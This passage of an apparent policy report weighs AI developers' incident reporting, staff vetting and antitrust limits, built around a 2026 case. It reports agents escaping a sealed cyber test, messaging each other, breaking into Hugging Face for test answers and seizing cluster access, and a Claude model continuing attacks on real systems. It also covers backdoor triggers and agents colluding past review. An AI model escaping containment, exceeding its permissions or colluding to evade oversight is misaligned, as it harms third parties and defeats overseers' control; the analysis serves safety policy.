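| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Ongoing, often before anything goes wrong | After an incident, by a deadline | As soon as someone identifies an incident |
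| Direction | Between all participants | Usually from a developer to an authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Oversight | Containing and repairing the damage |
| Actors | Developers, researchers, governments | Regulators and oversight bodies | The developer's own teams and those affected |
| Example | A company warns rivals that agents in separate tests can leave each other messages | A company tells California that a model it lost control of has injured someone | Engineers stop the agents and replace stolen passwords |

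In this vocabulary, telling a rival about an incident is information sharing, even if the incident is serious.

Near misses suit voluntary sharing better than compulsory reporting. Suppose an agent in a sealed test leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file. This harms nobody, and most such notes probably lead to nothing. A law that covered every oddity of this kind would overwhelm officials with reports, and companies would differ on what counted. Voluntary sharing doesn't need an exact definition, because an engineer who finds the note strange can ask engineers elsewhere whether they have seen anything similar.

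Companies will share less if doing so creates new legal duties. Suppose each near-miss report has a 1% chance of leading to an investigation that costs the sender $20 million. The expected cost is $200,000 per report, while most of the benefit goes to competitors. If legal protection cuts the chance to 0.01%, the expected cost falls to $2,000. A company's lawyers might well block a report at the higher cost but approve it at the lower one.

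The Forum's members are among the companies that would have to report, so they benefit from narrow legal duties, but the argument is still sound.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. In Europe, the AI Act sets a general duty to report incidents, and a voluntary code of practice adds deadlines. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code.

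| Rules | Who reports | What | To whom | By when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | "Critical safety incidents", mostly those that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police, if someone is in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Similar incidents, including ones a developer reasonably believes have happened | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
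| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk | Serious incidents and possible remedies | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |
| EU code of practice | Companies that signed it | The same, with deadlines by type of harm | The same | 2 days for severe disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

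California's thresholds for incidents are high. Losing control of a model counts as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains. A model deceiving its developer to get round controls also counts, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in a test meant to provoke it. A catastrophic risk is one that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

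New York's deadline is much shorter than California's 15 days, and it also applies to suspected incidents. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) calls this a significant reversal, because the governor had proposed matching California's deadline and requiring reports only of confirmed incidents.

The Forum worries that short deadlines force companies to guess at causes. However, California requires only four items in a report, according to the text of the law on the legal website Counsel Stack: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. Developers can amend the report when they learn more. New York requires the same four items, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

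None of these rules requires anyone to pass incident reports to other developers. California's officials may send a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The public can't get the reports through a records request, and officials may black out what a company calls a trade secret, as CalMatters (2025) reports. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish a yearly summary of anonymised, combined information. Other developers may learn something from the summary, but an incident in early 2027 might not appear in it until 2028.

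California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after they discover it, so a company that never checks its old test records faces no deadline for incidents it would have found only there.

### What happened in July 2026

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and cut the test environment off from the internet. AI agents got out through flaws in an internal service that supplied them with software, and used the same service to leave each other messages. Some then attacked Hugging Face, looking for the answers to their test. About 1,200 agents escaped and hundreds took part in the attack, according to the law firm Holland & Knight.

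The dates below come from the companies' own statements, mainly OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the technical report that OpenAI published with it, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an OpenAI agent leaves other agents a note asking for a missing file |
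| Late May | Agents reach the internet without permission, and an OpenAI team notices some of this |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the agents' messages, but they decide not to stop the test |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of the software service, and shuts it down |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests with a rebuilt service |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
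| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who is behind it, and says it has told the police |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI starts a new investigation |
| 20 July | The two companies find that they are looking at the same stolen credentials |
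| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public that its models were responsible |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts to review its own tests |
| 24 July | Anthropic identifies three break-ins by its models |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies the organisations affected |
| 30 July | Anthropic tells the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full technical report |

Anthropic checked 141,006 test runs and found six, the earliest from April, in which a Claude model had entered a real organisation's systems. Three organisations were affected. Two hadn't noticed anything, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published its findings.

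The cause was different from that of OpenAI's incident. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside company that ran the test environment, had left a connection open. Claude mostly treated the real systems as part of the exercise. The three models involved responded differently to signs that the targets were real. Opus 4.7 continued, Mythos 5 went back to treating the targets as simulated, and a newer research model stopped. Anthropic concludes that this was closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That conclusion is convenient for Anthropic and doesn't fit Opus 4.7 very well, since that model continued despite the signs.

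California's law may not have required OpenAI to report the break-in. The companies' accounts mention no deaths or injuries, and nothing close to $1 billion in damage. The clause on deception might apply, but it is debatable whether exploiting a software flaw counts as deceiving the developer. The EU code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches fits the case better, although the main model was an internal prototype and may fall outside the EU's rules.

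### What an earlier warning might have changed

OpenAI could hardly have warned other developers in May, because the people running its incident response didn't yet know about the problem. Those who responded to the 5 July outage didn't know that the message board existed or what the agents' communication meant. OpenAI admits that, in hindsight, it should have responded sooner to some early signals. It therefore failed first at internal reporting, which an agreement with competitors wouldn't have fixed.

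The rest of this comparison is inferred from the dates. Suppose the team that noticed the agents in late May had told the right people, and OpenAI had sent other developers a short warning: "Agents in our sealed tests have reached the internet and left each other messages. Check yours." Anthropic found its three break-ins within about a day of starting to look. If it had started on 27 May instead of 23 July, it could have told the victims eight weeks sooner. The warning would have come too late to prevent the April break-in, but it might have prevented any later ones.

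The general instruction to check mattered most, because Anthropic's problem was an open connection. A warning limited to the flaw in OpenAI's software service would have been less useful.

Anthropic and OpenAI both belonged to the Forum's information-sharing pilot at the time, yet Anthropic attributes its review to OpenAI's public statement of 21 July. This suggests that no private warning had led to a similar review earlier, though Anthropic may have received a warning that had little effect.

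Hugging Face might have benefited from an earlier warning too. In late May, OpenAI's agents had used credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed on the web. OpenAI has found no connection between this and the July intrusion, but a warning could have led Hugging Face to search for other exposed credentials before agents found 14 more on 10 July. An exchange confined to frontier developers wouldn't have helped, since Hugging Face wasn't one of the six companies in the pilot.

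Sharing information faster after the intrusion might have protected OpenAI itself. Hugging Face's investigators found the name of an OpenAI server among the traces the attackers left. If they had found it by 16 July and sent it to AI developers that day, OpenAI might have recognised its server four days sooner. OpenAI's agents were still active, and on 19 July they gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters.

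Safeguards on commercial models also hindered the response. Hugging Face tried to use these models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the safeguards blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model that it ran on its own computers. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to models through a programme for trusted defenders. Developers could agree on such access in advance, so that victims don't have to arrange it during an attack.

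The full report of 26 August gave other developers more information they could use. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Other developers can respond by flagging tasks that may be impossible and training agents to stop when they are stuck. OpenAI also said that, for the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

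These lessons came five weeks after the first disclosure. AI executives had been asking for more details since July, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI had reason to check its facts, but it could have sent developers a provisional list of things to inspect in the meantime.

The benefit seems to merit a rating of "moderate". One public report led a competitor to uncover break-ins that at least two victims had missed, which is stronger evidence of benefit than exists for most safety practices. But the damage had already happened. Reports of near misses could help more, if companies notice the near misses and recipients act on the reports.

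The "medium" rating for difficulty is about right too, although liability is only part of the reason. Filling in California's form takes little work, but finding the incident can mean checking more than 100,000 test runs and then recognising which oddities matter. Walker (2026) reports in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* that by late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of potential security incidents. That is too many to usefully send to competitors one by one.

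### Does disclosure bring lawsuits and investigations?

Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) reports that on 30 September 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic had both published accounts of break-ins by their models that summer. A cautious lawyer might conclude that they should not have published those accounts.

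The timing doesn't support that conclusion, because the FTC took its first steps before OpenAI's July disclosure, according to a person with knowledge of the inquiry quoted in The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. The disclosures may still have made matters worse for the companies. Mint's *FTC launches probe into OpenAI, Anthropic over ‘rogue’ AI agents* reports that a senior FTC official told Reuters the Hugging Face break-in had made the inquiry more urgent. The agency planned to demand documents and testimony from executives and to examine whether the companies had treated consumers unfairly or deceptively.

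On 29 September, a public interest law group sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. Walker writes that Florida's attorney general had asked a court the day before for a temporary injunction against OpenAI, citing press reports about undisclosed incidents. In the Florida case, information ended up in a legal argument even though the companies hadn't published it.

Reporting an incident adds less legal risk when others already know about it. OpenAI was unlikely to keep its role secret, because Hugging Face had gone to the police and had traces of an OpenAI server in its records. Speaking up quickly probably did OpenAI little harm and may have helped, since Hugging Face's chief executive said publicly that he believed there was no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Anthropic's own report, by contrast, created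 most of the evidence against it, because two of its victims had noticed nothing.

Liability therefore discourages reporting most when nobody else knows about the incident, which is also when other developers would learn the most from a report. Anthropic reported anyway, so fear of liability doesn't always prevent reporting. But Anthropic did so nine days after a rival had admitted something worse, and a company that has to go first may find it harder.

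### What rivals and attackers learn

OpenAI's first statement also revealed to competitors that an unreleased model, more capable than anything OpenAI was selling, could find unknown software flaws and combine them into a successful attack. The 2024 table's author feared this kind of disclosure.

Some of this was already public. In the same statement, OpenAI cited tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on the market, had carried out long cyber operations. The news also didn't set off an obvious race to build better hacking agents. On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei cited the incident when he called for the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk joined him the same day, according to Holland & Knight. But public statements don't show what companies' engineers were doing, and any of them could have read OpenAI's account as proof that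 groups of agents can achieve more than single ones.

Attackers are probably the greater worry. OpenAI expects criminals and hostile states to copy the way its agents divided up work and shared discoveries. It reported the flaws in the software service to the service's maker and helped check the fixes, which made its technical account less dangerous to publish. Describing the flaws to competitors before they were fixed would have been much riskier.

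A useful warning needs few of these details. A company could advise competitors to "check whether agents in separate tests can write to the same service" without revealing which of its models did this or how well. The table's "high" rating is right for detailed accounts of unreleased models and unfixed flaws, but too high for general lessons from an incident, especially one the company has already disclosed publicly.

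### Making reports safer to send

The simplest way to hide who sent a report is to remove the company's name, which works well in an industry with hundreds of firms but badly in one with a handful. If a report goes to the six companies in the Forum's pilot, each recipient knows it came from one of the other five. A mention of the testing partner or the model's size may narrow it down to one. Combining several incidents hides the sender better, but it takes time and removes details that engineers need.

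A *neutral recipient* can do more. Companies send their full reports to a trusted outsider, who asks follow-up questions, removes identifying details and passes on the lesson, much as in aviation's confidential reporting schemes. The outsider can also notice patterns across companies. Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company during a test, and blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, which had also run Anthropic's tests. Either company alone could see only one faulty test, but someone who received both reports would see that the companies shared a supplier and could warn its other customers. Whether a warning would have prevented a break-in depends on when each company discovered its own.

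It is difficult to find a neutral organization to receive incident reports. The Forum has channels for sharing them, but its members are the companies that would be reporting their own mistakes. METR is more independent and already sees confidential material at several developers. But the FTC planned to send its formal demands to METR as well, Mint reports. A company that confides in an outside evaluator therefore can't assume that its report will stay out of an investigation.

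So both the sender and the recipient of a report need legal protection. California exempts reports from public records requests, which keeps them from journalists and competitors, but the authorities can still use them. The state attorney general can seek fines from developers that break the law and may also forward reports to the federal government. A developer that volunteers a near miss therefore has much less confidentiality than it would in a private conversation.

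A stronger law could bar regulators and plaintiffs from using a voluntary report as evidence but let them use server logs, witnesses and other evidence, so the company could still be held liable for its conduct. Critics could fairly object that a careless company might rush to report to look cooperative, or use the protection to defend itself when a victim sues. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by protecting only prompt and honest reports, and by requiring the company to tell any victims directly.

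In July 2026 US Senator Mark Warner introduced the Secure AI Development Act, which would create a voluntary system for reporting AI safety incidents. The House's version of the yearly defence bill would set up a reporting programme within the Pentagon and protect whistleblowers who use it, according to Lau and colleagues.

Employees also need protection, because they may see a near miss before their managers do, as OpenAI's team did in late May. California lets certain employees report dangers to the authorities and exempts those reports from public records requests. That helps employees who no longer trust their company's internal reporting channels. An engineer who wants to ask a counterpart at another developer about a strange note in a log has no such protection, and may decide not to ask after the dismissals at OpenAI.

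## Are segregation of duties and background checks worth sharing?

Segregation of duties limits what a dangerous employee can do alone, and companies use background checks to avoid giving such people access at all. The 2024 table rates sharing segregation of duties practices as medium in difficulty, moderate in benefit and low in downside. It rates sharing background check practices as easy, with low benefit and low downside.

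A foreign company could pay an engineer at a frontier developer to copy the model weights. An engineer could also secretly change a model before its release, for example so that it drops its safeguards when a user types a certain phrase.

### Three ways to divide the work

| Control | Obstacle to copying the weights | Obstacle to changing the model | Cost in speed | How he might get round it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
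| Divided knowledge | He holds only part of the key that decrypts them | He doesn't know which hidden tests the final model must pass | Engineers can't fix problems outside their own area | Coaxing details out of colleagues |
| Divided authority | He can read the weights but can't change the rules on what may leave the network | A separate team checks that the released model is the one that passed the tests | Work waits at each handover | Persuading a manager who controls both teams |
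| Approval by two people | A colleague has to approve his access | A colleague has to approve his change | Engineers wait for approval | An accomplice, a careless approver or a stolen login |

Under the third control, as Anthropic's *Frontier model security* describes it, nobody has permanent access to the most important systems. An engineer who needs access asks a coworker, gives a business reason and gets it for a limited time. Large technology companies already use this method widely, and Anthropic thinks that even young AI companies have the resources to use it. If so, most developers don't need to learn the idea from a rival.

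Developers may need help keeping approvals fast. If engineers make 300 requests a day and wait ten minutes for each, the company loses 50 hours of work daily. If only the 12 requests that would expose a whole set of weights need approval, it loses two hours. Developers could usefully discuss which actions justify the delay.

Collusion is also harder when the system picks the approver at random instead of letting the requester choose. Suppose one employee in 1,000 would help a thief, and any of 200 colleagues can approve a request. There is an 18% chance that at least one of the 200 would help, though the thief would take a risk by asking around to find them. With random selection, the chance that a given request reaches a willing accomplice is only 0.1%. Random selection doesn't help against someone who steals a second employee's login, or against an administrator who can switch the approval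 system off.

### What developers have in place

In May 2025 Anthropic began requiring approval from two people for access to the weights of its most capable model. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* lists this among more than 100 security controls, along with stricter procedures for changing systems and limits on how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. These limits would slow a theft even if the people who approved the access were complicit.

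Anthropic aimed these controls mainly at attackers who don't work for a state. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, an essay critical of the company, quotes a version of its safety framework in which Anthropic promised robust controls against "basic insider risk" but excluded sophisticated or state-compromised insiders. An engineer who takes money from a foreign company might or might not fall under that exclusion.

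Developers also divide authority over releases, some much more clearly than others. The Future of Life Institute compared their 2025 policies. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the safety framework made the decision, which then went to the board and to a trust that helps oversee the company. At OpenAI, an internal group advised the company's leaders, who could reject its advice, and a board committee could reverse their decision. xAI's policy named no oversight body and didn't define how the company made these decisions. The institute found no public safety framework at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

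These arrangements do more to stop a rogue engineer than to stop a chief executive from rushing a release. Segregation of duties protects a company from its own staff, so it does nothing when the company's leaders want a reckless release. A board committee that can overrule the chief executive offers more protection against that, if its members are willing to use that power.

Approvals designed for staff may not work as well when AI agents write most of the code. An engineer who supervises ten agents, each making 20 changes a day, would need almost 17 hours a day to spend five minutes on each change, so will probably skim them or ask another agent to check. But two copies of the same model may overlook the same flaw, and agents can cooperate, as OpenAI's did in July 2026 when they left each other messages. A safer approach is to give each agent its own login with very limited access and keep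 human approval for weights and releases. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* describes a US House bill that would help federal civilian agencies restrict each agent to the access its job requires, but the bill doesn't cover AI developers' own systems.

The table's ratings for segregation of duties are about right if a company reserves the strictest controls for weights and releases. Sharing the method carries little risk, but sharing a list of the employees who can approve access would be riskier because a spy would know whom to bribe.

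### The case of Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he copied more than 2,000 pages of trade secrets to a personal account, according to trial evidence described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The secrets covered the chips, network cards and software that Google uses to train large models. They weren't model weights, but a competitor could have used them to build computers for training its own models.

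Google already had two-factor login, logs of file transfers and software meant to stop data leaks, according to TechTarget's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets*. Prosecutors said Ding got past the software by pasting text into a note-taking program, turning the notes into PDF files and uploading those. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* also describes two jobs Ding did not disclose. A Chinese start-up offered to make him its chief technology officer about three weeks after the first upload, and he later founded another Chinese company.

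Three days after Ding resigned in December 2023, Google learned that he had presented himself as a Chinese company's chief executive, according to Fortune's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms* (2024). Surveillance footage then showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge on three days when Ding was in China. Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say* (2024) reports that the colleague said Ding had asked for this. The colleague may have seen it as a small favour, so a control that relies on two people can fail even if only one of them means harm.

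A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of trade-secret theft and economic espionage. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that he knew or intended that his conduct would benefit China's government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The judge then sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

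A background check when Google hired Ding would probably have found nothing. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* describes an ordinary career in which he came to the United States in 2010 for a master's degree and worked for several Silicon Valley companies before Google. The thefts began three years after he was hired.

Later checks could have found more. He was in China for almost five months from October 2022 and spent part of that time meeting investors. In November 2023 he presented his own company at a conference in Beijing. If Google had noticed this at the time, it might have acted before he downloaded the files to his own computer in December.

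Requiring two people to approve access to weights wouldn't have stopped him, because he copied documents that he could read as part of his job. Tighter limits on what each employee could read might have reduced the loss, though someone who writes software for a data centre needs to know something about its chips.

### Vetting staff without singling out a nationality

"Easy" and "low" are therefore fair ratings for a single check at hiring. Repeated checks on outside jobs and unusual access probably help more, but they take more work and intrude more on people's lives.

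They also raise many false alarms. Suppose 2,000 employees have sensitive access and two of them are thieves. A check that flags 90% of thieves and 5% of honest people will flag about 100 honest employees and probably both thieves. So a flag is a good reason to review an employee's file transfers, but not to dismiss the employee.

Some politicians want companies to consider employees' nationality. In April 2026, Senators Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley asked nine AI companies how many Chinese nationals they employed, how many of those employees could access model weights, and which jobs were closed to them. The letter, reproduced in *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), cites a report that China's security ministry targets ethnic Chinese people abroad and that relatives in China make some of them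 easier to pressure.

Such pressure is a real risk, but nationality is a crude way to find it. A nationality rule would have flagged Ding along with every other Chinese national at Google, and would have missed an American citizen with the same secret job. It could also break US laws against national-origin discrimination and drive away good researchers. The judge overturned Ding's espionage conviction in August. Banks still cited it in an October letter to the Pentagon, according to IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models*. What remains of the case supports checking employees' outside business interests more than it supports checking their nationality.

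### Checking customers

Customer checks make more sense for high-risk features, such as a version of a model that answers detailed questions about viruses, than for ordinary chatbot use. A company that demanded a passport from every user would collect a lot of private data for little benefit.

A vaccine laboratory that wants this version might have to give its legal name, the names of the researchers who will use it and a description of their work. The developer could confirm these details with the laboratory, give access only to those researchers and monitor their use. xAI's 2025 policy allowed the company to restrict some functions to trusted parties, according to the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI's programme for trusted defenders is another example.

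Identity checks make it harder for a banned customer to return under another name. The fraudulent accounts that Anthropic found in the copying campaigns show how easily people can use false identities when accounts are cheap to open. But a check can't reveal what a real biologist intends to do, and a verified customer can lend someone a login as easily as Ding lent his badge. The check is also useless if a simple jailbreak gets the same answers from the public version of the model.

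A common standard is more useful for customer checks than for staff vetting, because customers can switch to another developer in minutes. The table's "low" rating for benefit is probably too pessimistic for customer checks on features like these, provided that most of the capable models have such checks. Open models that anyone can run privately will weaken the checks whatever the companies agree.

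### Sharing the procedure

A common vetting standard could specify which jobs need checks, what the checks cover, how often to repeat them, and how an employee can challenge a mistake. It would contain no names and little that a spy couldn't guess. An unfair standard could do harm, because an applicant whom one company wrongly excluded would face the same rule everywhere. The standard should therefore include an appeal and avoid using nationality as a substitute for evidence.

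The US government may write such a standard. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Jackson, 2026), proposed in June, would have the Pentagon issue guidance to its AI contractors on vetting, access controls and monitoring, based on how sensitive each role is. Under the amendment, contractors wouldn't have to adopt any of it.

S. 5601, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act of 2026, goes further. Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, introduced it in the Senate on 29 September. The Vanguard USA (2026) describes its main provisions:

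- It covers companies that have or seek Pentagon contracts worth at least $100 million in total for AI. They must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over three years, or use a model from a company that did.
- Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the Pentagon would have to issue rules requiring these contractors to report how they vet staff, control access, secure their supply chains and prevent theft of or tampering with models.
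- Contractors would also report known or suspected security incidents, such as espionage or sabotage. They would submit all this with each bid and recertify it at least every 90 days.
- They would have 72 hours to report anything that poses an acute risk to national security. The Pentagon would then have seven days to tell the armed services committees of both chambers.

The bill also calls for voluntary guidance on insider threats and a report to Congress within a year. In October it was before the Senate Armed Services Committee and still had to pass both chambers.

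S. 5601 would require companies to describe their precautions, but its reporting rules wouldn't set a minimum standard for vetting, and the reports wouldn't go to other developers. The Pentagon could still compare the reports and put the best ideas into its guidance, which would spread good methods without any company having to show a rival its defences. A developer that sells nothing to the Pentagon, directly or through a contractor, wouldn't have to report.

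### Sharing names

Sharing a list of rejected applicants or dismissed employees would be far more harmful than sharing a standard. Suppose five developers each wrongly reject 2% of honest applicants, and their mistakes are independent. An honest person who applies to all five has a 9.6% chance of being wrongly rejected at least once. That person can still work for one of the others, but if all five shared a list and obeyed it, nearly one in ten honest applicants could be shut out of every company.

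The list might also include people who did nothing wrong except annoy their employer. If OpenAI had put the three safety researchers it dismissed in 2026 on a shared list, its rivals might have treated a disputed accusation as fact. The Artificial Intelligence Whistleblower Protection Act would protect current and former staff from retaliation for reporting certain dangers, but it was still pending in November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

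Frontier developers compete for the same small group of researchers, so a shared list could also reduce competition for staff. If an employer could make its employees unemployable across the industry, they would have less power to ask for better pay or object to a risky release. A company could instead confirm, with an applicant's consent, that it had vetted them and found no problem. This would save the next employer some work without creating a blacklist.

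The safety case for sharing a list of banned customers is stronger, because someone who fails to get weapons advice from one model may try another within the hour. But a banned customer could be a student or a novelist, and someone who lost access to every leading model could lose their job. If one company's bans followed regional or ethnic patterns, sharing the list could spread those patterns to every company. The Reporter's *Sen. Banks introduce bill to help American AI companies combat Chinese espionage* describes a July 2026 bill on sharing threat information that would still prohibit boycotts unrelated to genuine security threats.

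The table's "low" downside rating is therefore right for sharing vetting procedures but wrong for sharing lists of people. When a warning about a customer is urgent, a developer can share the payment card or network address behind the suspicious requests, the reason for concern, and a date after which recipients should delete the warning. Each recipient should check its own records before banning a customer, and should let that customer appeal.

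## What do competition law and liability allow developers to share?

A shared blacklist of researchers could also break antitrust law. The downside ratings in the 2024 table exclude this kind of legal risk, though companies worry about it. In 2024 Anthropic asked American regulators for guidance on which kinds of safety coordination antitrust law permits. The law probably allows most of the sharing described so far, but it becomes a serious obstacle when developers agree on what to build or when to release it.

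### Two ways to judge an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Nearly every contract restrains somebody, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. As Felstead explains, they usually judge reasonableness by one of two standards.

Agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output are illegal *per se*, which means a court condemns them without asking whether they did any good. If two developers agreed to charge at least $30 a month for their safest models to fund more safety research, that would be price fixing even if they spent the extra money on that research.

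Courts judge most other agreements by the *rule of reason*, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Felstead expects most joint red teaming and exchanges of incident reports to pass this test. Courts sometimes apply it to a restriction they would normally condemn outright, if the product couldn't exist without some cooperation. The Supreme Court did so in a 1984 case about televised college football, because teams can't play each other without agreeing on rules. It still ruled against the colleges' association for limiting the number of televised games.

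A safety motive does not automatically provide a defence under either standard. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to poor engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Developers can still argue that testing models together gives customers better products, but Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that they would struggle to argue that competition itself makes AI too dangerous.

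The Justice Department and the FTC enforce antitrust law, but state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can also sue, and private plaintiffs who win get triple damages. If an illegal slowdown delays by six months an improvement worth $5 a month to each of 10 million subscribers, the subscribers lose $300 million and the developers could owe them $900 million.

### Protections that already exist

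In a 2014 joint statement on cybersecurity, the Justice Department and the FTC said that companies are unlikely to break antitrust law by carefully sharing technical information, such as the signature of a piece of malware or a way to block it. They did not extend this assurance to prices, output or business plans. Mondaq considers the statement a useful model for sharing information about weaknesses in AI systems, but not for coordinating the pace of development.

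Congress went further in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts exchanges of cyber-threat information from antitrust law. The 2014 statement only describes how two agencies read the law, whereas an exemption also binds courts and private plaintiffs. The act easily covers a warning about stolen passwords, but it may not cover a warning that a model has started deceiving its testers.

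The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 protects joint research and the writing of technical standards. Courts must judge this work by the rule of reason, and if participants notify the government, the act limits any damages to the actual loss, which would be $300 million in the example above. Developers who signed a contract to design red-teaming protocols together would probably qualify. But the act's protection for joint ventures does not cover most exchanges of information about prices, costs or marketing, or agreements that restrict the sale of products.

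A company can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a *business review letter*. The department may reply that it doesn't intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it won't say. Even a favourable letter states only the department's present intention and doesn't stop anyone else from suing. Felstead suspects that developers haven't asked because a refusal to answer would leave them more exposed.

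European Union law has a similar ban, but under the treaty an agreement can still be lawful if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves enough of it in place. A separate regulation automatically exempts some joint research, but not agreements to limit output. In Europe, developers therefore have a clearer way to argue that joint safety research is worthwhile, but a coordinated slowdown would also be risky there.

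### The dispute of 2026

In April, before anyone had publicly asked for an exemption, reporters asked Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, about developers' exchange of information on model copying. He declined to discuss it but said his staff monitored information-sharing in AI, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

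The argument became public on 12 September, when Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers slow down so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a misaligned group of models might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet.

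Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company admits embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what its rivals did. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Third, governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. Holland & Knight reports that the second step could include limits on computing power, training runs and the use of AI to improve AI. In a footnote, Amodei wrote that some of this would need "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions".

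OpenAI's Sam Altman, by contrast, said on 14 September that the company wouldn't wait for an exemption. The next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said OpenAI had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). He compared this work to safety cooperation between airlines. The two companies may not disagree much about the law, since exchanging safety information carries much less legal risk than agreeing to slow down.

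Four current and former competition officials responded within about a week, and none of them supported an exemption:

- Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said he would be deeply sceptical of any request and suspected the companies of wanting protection from competitors.
- Lina Khan, his predecessor, argued that existing law already deals with dangerous and untested products.
- Stanley Woodward, who now heads the antitrust division, thought existing law left room for safety work and offered a meeting to any developer with a concern.
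- Jonathan Kanter, who used to head the division, said that genuine cooperation on safety is already legal, and that companies can make safe products without coordinating.

Woodward also said on 17 September that the government was considering whether to update the 2014 statement to cover AI. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reported that no developer had asked to see him by then. On 7 October, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

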